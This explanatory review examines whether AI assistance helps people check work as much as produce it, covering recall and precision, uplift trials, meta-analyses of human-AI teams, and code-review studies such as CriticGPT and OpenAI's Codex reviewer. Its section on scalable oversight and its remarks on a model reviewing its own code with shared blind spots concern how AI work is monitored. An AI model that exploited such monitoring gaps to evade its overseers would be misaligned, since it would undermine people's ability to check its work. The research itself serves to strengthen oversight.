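# Does AI assistance help people check work as much as it helps them produce it?

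## What counts as checking, and how would equal help be measured?

Large language models, the AI systems behind tools such as ChatGPT, help people write computer code, reports, legal documents and clinical notes. They can also read and comment on existing work, but they may not help as much with checking as with writing. For example, a tool that doubles a programmer's output may do much less for the colleague who has to find the bugs.

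Producing means making a piece of work. Checking means deciding whether an existing piece of work is right and finding what is wrong with it. Finding the fault matters because a correct verdict alone is little help to whoever has to repair the work. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked twelve AI models whether short pieces of hardware-design code met their specifications, then audited the reasons behind the correct "buggy" verdicts. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled 74% of the faulty pieces as faulty but named the real defect in only 41%.

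Talk about AI and review also tends to run together three situations:

- A person checks human work with AI help, such as an editor who reads a colleague's report with an AI proofreader's marks on it.
- A person checks AI work unaided, such as a programmer who reads through a function that a chatbot has just written.
- A person checks one AI's work with help from an AI, which may be a different model or another copy of the same one.

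*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared the last two situations at OpenAI. Contractors reviewed ChatGPT's code either alone or starting from comments by CriticGPT, a critic model, which is an AI system trained or prompted to point out flaws. Results from one situation may not apply to another. Studies of people checking AI work unaided can show how hard that work is to check, but not how much assistance would help. When an AI comments on an AI's work, it may miss the same kinds of flaws that the AI that produced the work missed, which is less of a worry when a person produced the work.

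### Recall, precision, severity and time

Two ratios do most of the work in measuring a checker:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{real errors found}}{\text{all real errors}}\qquad\text{precision}=\frac{\text{real errors found}}{\text{everything reported as an error}}$$

Doctors call recall "sensitivity". The formula for precision is the one in Google's machine learning course, with "true positive" meaning a real error found and "false positive" meaning a false alarm. Raising one ratio tends to lower the other. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques making more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include trivial complaints or bugs that did not exist. A checker who rejects everything has perfect recall. GPT-4.1 came some way towards this in Mahmud's test, missing under 2% of the faulty pieces but rejecting 59% of the correct ones.

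Both ratios count a security hole and a clumsy variable name equally, so severity needs its own measure. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, raters judged separately whether a critique had left out any clear and severe problem and whether it contained nitpicks. *CR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers on pull requests (code changes proposed for review before merging), reported recall by defect type and severity. All the AI reviewers found high-severity defects more often than minor ones, and none found any memory faults. A single overall recall figure would have hidden both results. Some severity labels, though, are closer to a scale of obviousness than of harm. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) graded errors in scientific papers as subtle, clear or blatant, and a "subtle" citation error may be easier or harder to spot than a "subtle" mathematical one.

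Help with checking can also be measured by the time it saves. The OpenAI contractors took a median of about fifty minutes over each critique, so a tool that let them reach the same findings in twenty-five would have helped.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor summary of checking performance when errors are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) studied a breast screening service where about 0.3% of patients had cancer. A reader who called every scan there healthy would have been about 99.7% accurate but found no cancers. Precision, the share of flagged items that are actually flawed, also depends on how common errors are. For a checker who finds 70% of flawed items and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones, precision is 78% if half the items are flawed, but about 3% if one in a hundred is.

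### One example, several answers

Suppose that 20 of 100 files contain an error. An unaided reviewer finds 12 of the flawed files in ten hours. A reviewer with an AI's comments finds 14 in eight. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Unaided | Aided | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 70% | up 10 points, or 17% in relative terms |
| Flawed files missed | 8 | 6 | down 25% |
| Hours spent | 10 | 8 | down 20% |
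| Errors found per hour | 1.2 | 1.75 | up 46% |

Now suppose that the same AI lets authors write 46% more files per hour. An enthusiast could correctly calculate that it helps reviewers exactly as much as authors, and a sceptic could use the 17% to calculate, also correctly, that it helps reviewers little more than a third as much.

Errors found per hour makes the assistance look most effective, but it is the least trustworthy measure in the table. Most of its rise comes from speed, and it can rise even when checking gets worse. For example, a reviewer who skims all 100 files in four hours, finding 8 errors and missing 12, scores two per hour, well above either reviewer in the table. Relative recall has the opposite problem because it is capped. Output can double or triple, but a reviewer who starts at 60% can improve by at most two-thirds, so comparing percentage gains puts checking at a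 disadvantage. Missed errors are a fairer measure in this respect because their number can halve repeatedly.

The table also leaves out false alarms. If the unaided reviewer wrongly flagged 3 sound files and the aided reviewer wrongly flagged 10, precision would fall from 80% to 58% and accuracy from 89% to 84%, even though recall rose.

In the rest of this report, help with checking mainly means a rise in recall, or equivalently a fall in the share of errors missed. False alarms also count, as does time where the experimenters recorded it. The fairest comparison with producing is between hours saved in writing and hours saved in reviewing, and between better drafts and fewer missed errors. Even if AI helps equally with both, the number of missed errors may rise if the volume of work grows.

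### Beating the person and beating both

All of these comparisons are between a person with AI help and a person without it. A stricter test asks whether the person and the AI do better together than either does alone, which researchers call complementarity or synergy. If an AI on its own would have found 16 of the 20 flawed files, with no more false alarms, the aided reviewer in the example did better than the unaided reviewer but worse than the AI alone.

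*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two cases from a single research team. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When they classified images of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Only the bird task showed complementarity, meaning that the combination beat both the person and the AI working alone. Across 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, the combination beat the unaided person by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. Those experiments mostly predate today's models, but the distinction between these two comparisons still applies. When researchers report that AI helped, they nearly always mean that the combination beat the unaided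 person, which is the easier test.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, trace the difference to what happens in individual cases. For yes-or-no decisions, the pair beats the unaided person if the AI changes the person's mind for the better more often than for the worse, and it beats the AI if the person overrules the AI rightly more often than wrongly. In the hotel experiment, wrongful departures from the AI's answer must have outnumbered rightful ones by about four in every hundred reviews, the gap between 73% and 69%. Complementarity therefore depends on whether the person and the AI can correct each other's mistakes. Campagner and colleagues found that it is possible even with some automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, so long as the person and the AI go wrong on different cases.

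Complementarity is possible even when the AI is more accurate than individual people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI fact-check sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time and the AI 87.7%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the AI decided the cases where it was confident and the rest were decided by a majority vote of several people who saw the evidence the AI had gathered.

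### Why the supervision of AI depends on this

Developers train AI assistants partly on human judgements of their answers. McAleese and colleagues note that people usually find it faster and easier to evaluate an answer than to write an ideal one, and the method takes advantage of this. It stops working once even experts cannot reliably tell a good answer from a bad one that looks good. Scalable oversight means methods of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably judge unaided, often by giving the judges AI help. (Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also suggest checking a very large number of items.) This approach relies on assisted checking, in which a person sees an AI's comments, flags or recommendations on the work. It will be hard to make it work if better models make work much harder to judge but make judges only slightly better.

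### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is the change in a person's performance on a task when they have access to AI, compared with doing the same task without it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* that the word is a little optimistic, since some uplift studies find that AI made people worse. The usual design is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers choose a task and a way of scoring it, recruit participants, and randomly assign some of them to use the AI. Because assignment is random, the groups should on average differ only in access to AI, so the difference between their scores estimates its effect. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such studies. The median study had 110 participants.

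A direct comparison of how much AI helps people produce work and how much it helps them check it would need four groups working on the same material: authors with and without the AI, and reviewers with and without it. If the two effects are instead measured in separate studies, differences in people, tasks and models also affect the comparison.

Even a well-run trial goes out of date. An experimenter can rerun a software benchmark on a new model overnight, but an uplift study needs new participants. The evaluation group METR (2026) reports that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer over tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. When ten of them returned for a second study that began that August, the estimate was 18% less time, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. METR considers the new figure unreliable because developers increasingly declined to take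 part, not wanting to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without it. Control groups therefore become harder to recruit as the tools become more useful. Lower pay in the second study also discouraged participation.

Participants' inexperience can make a trial understate or overstate the benefit of AI assistance. One practitioner in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* expected a complete novice to show little uplift because they didn't know how to use the tool, but to do better six months later. That would make trials understate the benefit. But participants may also be new to the task, in which case trials overstate it. Jain and colleagues kept testing their pool of fact-checkers as it gained practice. Unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and showing the checkers evidence, which had earlier helped on the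 hard cases, no longer made a measurable difference. Adding the AI's verdicts and confidence to the evidence made the practised checkers worse.

Participants also know whether they are using an AI, so researchers can't give the control group a placebo. Control participants with internet access can use a chatbot without the researchers knowing.

A further problem for experiments on checking is that recall can't be computed unless the experimenters know where all the errors are. The simplest way to know is to insert them. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the standard justification, which is that natural errors are hard to control. The experimenters therefore inserted exactly one error into each of a set of otherwise correct chains of reasoning. A careful design also includes clean copies, as *Auditing AI peer reviewers* does, because false alarms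 are easiest to count in text with no errors.

AI checkers usually find planted errors more easily than natural ones. On the same 42 hardware designs, Mahmud's twelve models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud suggests this is because a planted bug changes one visible symbol, while a model's own bug sits inside code that the model generated to look right. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), automated checks on database queries stopped at least 70% of every kind of planted error but only 43.7% of the wrong answers a model had actually given. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a larger drop, with AI code reviewers' scores on a combined measure of precision and recall falling by 92% on real bugs alone.

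Planted errors can be harder to catch than natural ones. McAleese and colleagues asked their contractors to plant bugs that an AI critic would miss at least one time in three, and the resulting bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch than the natural ones they had collected. Those natural bugs, however, had all been caught by a person once already. The direction of the bias therefore depends on who plants the errors and how. When measuring uplift, the main worry is errors that an AI spots easily and a person does not, because they inflate the aided group's score without changing the unaided group's.

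Errors are also more common in experiments than in real work, which can make people look better at catching them. Evans and colleagues slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of the same radiologists later read all 100 scans in one sitting, knowing it was a study, they missed 12%. Recall rose 18 points without AI, nearly twice the gain from AI in the invented example. The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the frequency of cancer, but experiments done entirely in the laboratory point the same way. In one by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when half of all cases contained one, 16% when a tenth did,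 and 30% when a hundredth did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that mixing extra known targets into a search made people better at finding the rare real ones, apparently because they came to expect targets more often.

When a fifth or a half of the files in an experiment are flawed, unaided reviewers therefore look better than they would at work, and the AI may have less to add. The experiment also hides much of the harm from the AI's false alarms, which is greatest where nearly every file is sound.

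## How much does AI help people produce, and do pooled studies find the same help for judging?

In most experiments, AI lets people write and analyse faster, and often slightly better. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, measured both effects with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, giving each person either a randomly chosen one of thirteen language models or no AI. Most participants came from the online research platform Prolific, after a screening that rejected about 90% of applicants. Their tasks took 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report, analysing the results of a product test and evaluating contracts with suppliers. An acceptable submission earned $15, and one that scored at least 5 out of 7 earned another $15. The graders had more than five years' experience in the same profession.

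Workers with AI earned $1.24 a minute in base pay, 81% more than the $0.69 earned by those without it. Every acceptable submission earned the same base pay, so this measures speed. A person who earned 81% more per minute would be finishing each task in about 45% less time. The average time saved across the group may have been different, because averaging earnings per minute gives extra weight to the fastest workers. The average grade for quality also rose from 3.32 to 3.91, about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the grades were spread). With bonuses included, pay per minute rose by 146%.

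The gains depended heavily on the task. On analysis and writing, AI raised base pay by $0.83 a minute and grades by 0.82 points. On tasks that required several steps in other software, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gains were $0.18 and 0.27 points, and neither was statistically significant. Participants had only a text chatbot with few tools, so these results are weak evidence about current AI agents, which can operate the software themselves.

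Merali also estimated that each year of progress in the models cut task time by 8%, by fitting a line through people's task times and the release dates of their models. Merali counted workers without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Part of the 8% may therefore come from having AI at all, which would overstate the progress from one model to the next. Merali attributes 56% of the improvement to developers using more computation to train models, and the rest to better methods. That split is very uncertain, because the estimated effect of computation could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.31).

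### Better models did not lead to better assisted work

For the analysis and writing tasks, Merali also collected answers from the models alone and had them graded by the same standard. A tenfold increase in training computation raised the models' grades by about half a point, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7. People without AI averaged 3.52. People with AI averaged about 4.3, and the strength of their model made no measurable difference.

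The weaker models scored about 3.3 to 3.7 alone, and the people who had them scored higher than that. The strongest models scored 5 to 6 alone, but the people who had them handed in worse work than the models would have produced by themselves.

Merali's explanation is that people can improve a draft only if it is not much better than their own work, and that they lower the quality of better drafts towards their own level. Merali also suggests that people aim for a fixed standard and stop when they reach it. That would explain why people with strong models did not polish the drafts, but not why they made them worse. Anyone who had submitted the best model's answer unchanged would probably have earned the bonus.

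Participants may instead have got worse drafts. If they gave the model only part of the instructions, or asked for one section at a time, they never saw an answer that deserved a 6. The result may also be partly due to chance. The data fit a flat line well (p ≈ 0.85), but with only thirteen models, they may also fit a modest rise.

If Merali is right, people with the strongest models struggled to check drafts. Someone who receives a draft that deserves a 6 has little left to write, and mostly needs to recognise that it is good and find its few faults. People who made such drafts worse by editing them made the same mistake as those who overruled a more accurate AI about fake hotel reviews. However, the experiment cannot separate the effects of bad judgement from those of bad prompting.

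### Programmers write far more code but release only a little more software

Trials of earlier coding assistants mostly found that programmers finished tasks faster, by 21% to 56%. An exception was METR's early 2025 study, which found a 19% slowdown, with an uncertainty range from 2% to 39%. METR's second study included ten returning developers and 47 new ones. METR estimated that AI cut the new developers' task times by only 4%, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because developers held back some tasks. Some developers also told METR that AI affected the quality of their code, or how much testing and documentation they did, which a comparison of task times doesn't measure.

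Programmers' own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed may have risen more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data.

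METR doubts even the lower figures. Developers in its early 2025 study overestimated the benefit of AI by about 40 percentage points, and METR's staff, who were more likely to know about that error, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

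*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) gave every participant the same task, so nobody could hold back tasks that suited AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning an AI model (training it further), using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measured the gain from a better model, not the total benefit of AI. Still, a speedup that large between two models makes results from 2025 look out of date.

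The size of the gain also depends on what counts as output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work unattended. The estimated effects of adopting all three were:

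| Measure of output | Multiple of previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions of the software) | 1.3 |

The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some may have adopted them just as they were about to get busier. To look for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI and checked that adopters had not already been speeding up. They also found that new apps had become more common in most of the app marketplaces they examined, but people were not using new apps any more than before.

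To explain why releases rose so much less than code, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights,

$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{\rho}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

where $Y$ is finished output, $X$ is the code that arrives from the previous stage and $H$ is the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which is low and makes $\rho$ equal to −3. If $X$ and $H$ both start at 1, doubling the code raises finished output by only 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. (The equal weights are an illustration, so the exact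 percentages don't matter.)

Getting past that limit takes more human effort at the later stages, or AI that makes that effort more productive or unnecessary. Help with checking therefore matters even to a company that only wants to release more software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found signs of this bottleneck in data from 718 firms, where code reviews took longer after the firms adopted AI agents.

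Gains in other kinds of work are usually smaller than the growth in code. Demirer and colleagues cite a review in which most productivity effects range from 15% to 50%, across fields including coding, customer support, consulting, writing and law. Merali cites a 2024 study by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz that found significant gains in legal analysis. Most of the estimates come from early chatbots and autocomplete, so they are probably too low for current models.

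### People gained about as much when deciding as when creating

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues is the nearest thing to a broad comparison between help with producing and help with judging. It separates creation tasks, in which people give an open-ended response such as a piece of text, from decision tasks, in which they choose from a set of options or give a number. To combine scores in different units, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

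$$g=\frac{\text{average score with AI}-\text{average score of the baseline}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

with a small correction for experiments that had few participants. If scores follow a bell curve, the average gain of 0.64 over unaided people would lift a middling person above about 74% of people working without AI.

The choice of baseline makes a great deal of difference to the comparison between creating and deciding (the ranges are 95% confidence intervals):

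| Person with AI compared with | Creation tasks (34 effect sizes) | Decision tasks (336 effect sizes) |
|---|---|---|
| the person alone | +0.52 (0.11 to 0.93) | +0.65 (0.54 to 0.76) |
| the AI alone | +1.07 (0.65 to 1.49) | +0.22 (−0.14 to 0.57) |
| the better of the two | +0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |

Other researchers tend to cite the bottom row. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, summarises it as performance losses in decision-making and gains in content creation. The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, although the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. A reader who saw only this summary might conclude that AI helps people create but not judge.

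The top row contradicts that. In the pooled studies, people gained about as much from AI, compared with working alone, when they were deciding as when they were creating. The difference between 0.65 and 0.52 is well within the margin of error. However, the estimate for creation is very imprecise because only 9% of the effect sizes came from creation tasks. The true gain in those tasks could be much smaller than the gain in decision tasks, or noticeably larger.

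Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks came out ahead in the bottom row because a person and an AI can divide creative work, with the person supplying the ideas and the AI filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. Only three experiments gave them separate parts of the task in advance.

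Another possible reason is that the AI in the creation experiments was weak. The middle row shows that it did far worse alone than with a person. Across all the tasks, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better. Merali's results fit this explanation, because people writing reports, which is a creation task, did worse with the strongest models than those models did alone. The advantage of creation tasks may therefore have depended on the AI of 2020 to 2023, and may already be gone.

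### Later studies find a similar gain with generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents searched for papers, decided which ones qualified and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers and had almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35.

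The gain of 0.53 may be too high. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers do not publish disappointing results. The shortfall of 0.35 is based on only 171 effect sizes, because few experimenters had tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the most unusual experiments. Still, the newer studies don't support the idea that people were getting better at working with AI. *Confirmation bias* notes that the original meta-analysis found no overall shortfall when it counted only studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have been a sign of such improvement.

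Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people gained more when the AI was better at the task than they were. The AI clearly outperformed people in decision tasks, while the two performed about equally well in creation tasks. This gives no reason to think that people get less help with deciding, and they may get more. But these comparisons are exploratory, since the experiments also differed in their participants, tools and measures. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people gained more when they and the AI handled different parts of a task, and when the AI gave an explanation, although the 2024 analysis had found no significant benefit from explanations.

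These averages also leave out the effects of practice, which can change the measured benefit, as it did for Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the original meta-analysis, argues that researchers should build learning into their experiments and test its effects.

### Deciding is not the same as checking

Even a precise estimate for decision tasks would not settle how much AI helps people check work. Telling a fake hotel review from a real one is close to checking, but predicting a house price or naming a bird is not, because there is no piece of work to examine. The form of the help differs too. In a typical decision experiment, the AI offers its own answer, which the person can accept or reject. An AI code reviewer points to particular lines and describes what might be wrong, and the person must work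 out whether each reported problem is real and whether the AI has missed any.

Vaccaro and colleagues' definitions would place some checking under creation rather than decision tasks. A programmer who lists the bugs in a pull request is giving an open-ended response, which would count as creation. If the programmer only had to approve or reject the pull request, the task would be a decision.

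## Do programmers find more bugs when an AI helps them review code?

Two experiments from 2024 compared programmers who reviewed code alone with programmers who started from an AI's review. In one, the AI made no difference to how many planted problems people found. In the other, it made their reviews substantially more thorough. Both used models from the GPT-4 family, so the age of the model does not explain the different results.

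### Professional developers found no more of the planted problems

For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues recruited 29 developers, all but one of them working professionals, with an average of 11.4 years' programming experience. They reviewed small programs, such as a maze generator and a to-do list manager, that were 75 to 528 lines long and needed no specialist knowledge. Each of the six programs had a Java and a Python version, and the experimenters planted 48 problems across the twelve versions. About 70% of the problems, such as duplicated code or documentation that didn't match what the code did, made the code harder to maintain. The rest were faults in how the program worked.

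Each developer was asked to review three programs, one in each condition:

- The developer wrote a review from scratch.
- The developer started from a review by GPT-4, which had received the code and a one-sentence request for a detailed review.
- The developer started from a review that listed exactly the planted problems. The experimenters wrote it, had ChatGPT reword it, and told the developers that it was automatically generated.

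In the second and third conditions, developers could keep, edit or delete the comments and add their own. Tufano and colleagues analysed 72 reviews, 24 from each condition, with the same mix of programs in each.

| | From scratch | From GPT-4's review | From a complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
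| Minutes taken (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Minutes taken (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Reviewer's confidence, out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Reviewers kept 89% of GPT-4's points on average, which made their reviews longer, but they found no more of the planted problems than without its help. GPT-4's own reviews already contained 42% of those problems, so the reviewers added very few. If they had independently found their usual half and added it to GPT-4's 42%, they would have reached about 71%, allowing for overlap.

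They fell short of that because they mostly looked at the lines GPT-4 had flagged. Developers working from scratch commented on 484 different lines of code in total, while those who started from GPT-4's reviews commented on 371. Reviewers of the same program also found more similar problems when they started from GPT-4's reviews, which makes a second reviewer less useful.

Most of the extra points GPT-4 raised were minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of each problem from 1 (no need to fix it before approving the code) to 3 (a showstopper). The planted problems averaged 2.2, the extra problems that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's extra points averaged 1.6. The two raters agreed only modestly, so the gap between 1.8 and 1.6 means little, but the planted problems were clearly more serious than GPT-4's extra points. GPT-4 missed one planted problem in which a number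 converter used base 8 for hexadecimal, which is base 16.

The third condition was meant to imitate a future tool that finds every important problem. Developers kept nearly all of its comments, so they nearly always reported every planted problem. They still saved no time, because they read each comment and checked it against the code. They spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 for those who started without any. Reviews took longer on average in both AI conditions, but the differences could be due to chance, and the experimenters had to discard 13 of the 72 timings.

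With only 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a useful benefit. Tufano and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's review did not change the odds of finding a planted problem, but the standard error is large enough that it could have halved or doubled them. A reviewer who finds 50% of the problems unaided might therefore find anywhere from about a third to two thirds with the AI's review. The evidence that reviewers looked where the AI pointed is stronger than the evidence that they found the same share of problems.

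### OpenAI's contractors wrote more thorough reviews

McAleese and colleagues trained their critic model, CriticGPT, mainly on planted bugs. A contractor inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractor then ranked this description along with three AI critiques of the altered code. Knowing about one bug made the ranking easier, because the contractor could see which critiques had caught it. On unaltered code, contractors agreed less about which critique was best, and critic models trained only on those rankings performed much worse.

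OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly a person would rate a critique. It then trained the critic by reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Developers train ChatGPT's ordinary answers in much the same way. When the finished critic reviewed a piece of code, it generated 28 candidate critiques and the system kept the one with the highest value of

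$$\text{reward score}+\lambda\times\text{number of passages criticised}$$

A larger $\lambda$ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false alarms. The standard setting produced about four comments per critique.

To measure the effect of assistance, McAleese and colleagues gave some contractors a review form already filled in with the critic's comments. Other contractors then rated the results without knowing who or what had written them. The critic, the contractors and the two together compared as follows:

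- **Planted bugs caught:** CriticGPT caught many more than unaided contractors did. So did ordinary ChatGPT when prompted to write a critique.
- **Thoroughness on natural bugs:** Contractors with CriticGPT left out clear and severe problems much less often than contractors alone, but did no better than CriticGPT alone.
- **Invented bugs and nitpicks:** Contractors alone produced the fewest and the AI models the most. Contractors with CriticGPT came in between.

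The contractors therefore passed the easier test of beating an unaided person. They did not beat the critic at finding bugs, but they removed some of its false alarms. Lowering $\lambda$ would also have reduced false alarms, but the critic would then have missed more bugs. For a given number of false alarms, the critic and contractor together were more thorough than the critic alone at any setting of $\lambda$, which is a form of complementarity.

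McAleese and colleagues also tested the critic beyond code, on ChatGPT training examples that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the example with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second contractors re-rated "flawless" examples without a critique, only 6% got similarly poor ratings. This comparison exaggerates how much the critique helped the second contractor, because the critic had already picked out the examples most likely to be flawed. That selection is also useful, but it is different from helping people find more problems in the same piece of work.

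### Why the two experiments disagree

CriticGPT's special training cannot fully explain why its results differed from those of Tufano and colleagues' GPT-4, which had only a short prompt. Ordinary ChatGPT also caught far more planted bugs than OpenAI's contractors did.

The difference between the two experiments probably had more to do with the reviewers. Tufano and colleagues' developers found half of the planted problems unaided, slightly more than GPT-4 did. OpenAI's contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and reviewed answers to whatever programming questions ChatGPT's users had asked, so they often didn't know the library involved. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors caught fewer bugs than the AI mainly because they wrote fewer comments. The AI was therefore much better than the reviewers in OpenAI's experiment, but no better in Tufano and colleagues'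 experiment. In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of generative AI, people also gained more from an AI that was better at the task than they were.

The experiments also measured different things. Tufano and colleagues checked whether each review mentioned each planted problem, most of which concerned maintainability. McAleese and colleagues had raters judge on a seven-point scale whether a critique had missed any severe problems, and longer critiques tended to score higher. Raters using that scale might also have scored the longer reviews in Tufano and colleagues' experiment as more thorough. McAleese and colleagues didn't report whether the critic's help changed how long a review took.

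Still, people behaved similarly in both studies. OpenAI's contractors often deleted the critic's comments but seldom added any, and Tufano and colleagues' developers added few of the planted problems that GPT-4 had missed. In effect, people edited the AI's review instead of doing their own and combining the two. When people work this way, they find about as many of the bugs as the AI does, or slightly more. A reviewer who would find half the bugs alone therefore gains nothing from an AI that finds 42% of them, but a great deal from one that finds them all.

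### OpenAI's deployed reviewer makes fewer comments on purpose

CriticGPT was given only short pieces of code, and its makers considered its rate of false alarms still quite high. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI later built into its coding agent, Codex. It can search the whole codebase and run code. When they gave GPT-5 those abilities, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when they gave it only the proposed change.

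They also give a formula for the value of showing a comment to a programmer. If $p$ is the probability that the comment is correct, $S$ the cost that a correct comment saves, $V$ the cost of verifying it and $F$ the extra damage from a false alarm, the value is

$$pS-V-(1-p)F$$

The programmer pays $V$ whether or not the comment turns out to be right. Rearranging shows that a comment is worth making only if

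$$p>\frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. A bug that would take ten hours to sort out later is worth mentioning even if there is only a 2.5% chance that it is real. One that would take twenty minutes is worth mentioning only if it is more likely than not to be real. A flaw that would take less than five minutes is never worth mentioning, even if the AI is certain about it, because checking the comment takes longer than sorting out the flaw later.

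The formula alone does not require high precision, since a warning about a severe enough bug can be worth raising even if it is probably wrong. OpenAI favours precision because programmers stop using a tool that is slow or noisy, and an unused tool catches no bugs. Trębacz and colleagues therefore accepted somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, though users can adjust the balance with written instructions. OpenAI can accept more false alarms to catch more mistakes in the automated checks it uses while training its coding models, because no programmer has to read those warnings.

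The formula also values each comment separately, so it ignores what happens when the tool makes no comment. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee. If programmers look less carefully at code that the AI has passed, the bugs it leaves unreported to keep its precision high become more likely to reach users.

OpenAI's figures show that programmers often find the comments useful. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written by itself, and the author changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. The gap may arise because the same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, and so may overlook the same problems in both roles. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer found fewer of the bugs in Codex's code than in human code, and the gap widened when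 it had less computation. But people and Codex also make different kinds of changes, and Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both.

These percentages are closer to precision than to recall. An author who changes the code has judged a comment worth acting on, although authors sometimes act on bad advice and ignore good advice. The percentages leave out the bugs that the AI missed, and they cannot show whether a human reviewer catches more bugs with the tool than without it. OpenAI also reports that fewer merged pull requests now need bug fixes, which is closer to the right measure, but OpenAI gives no numbers or comparison group.

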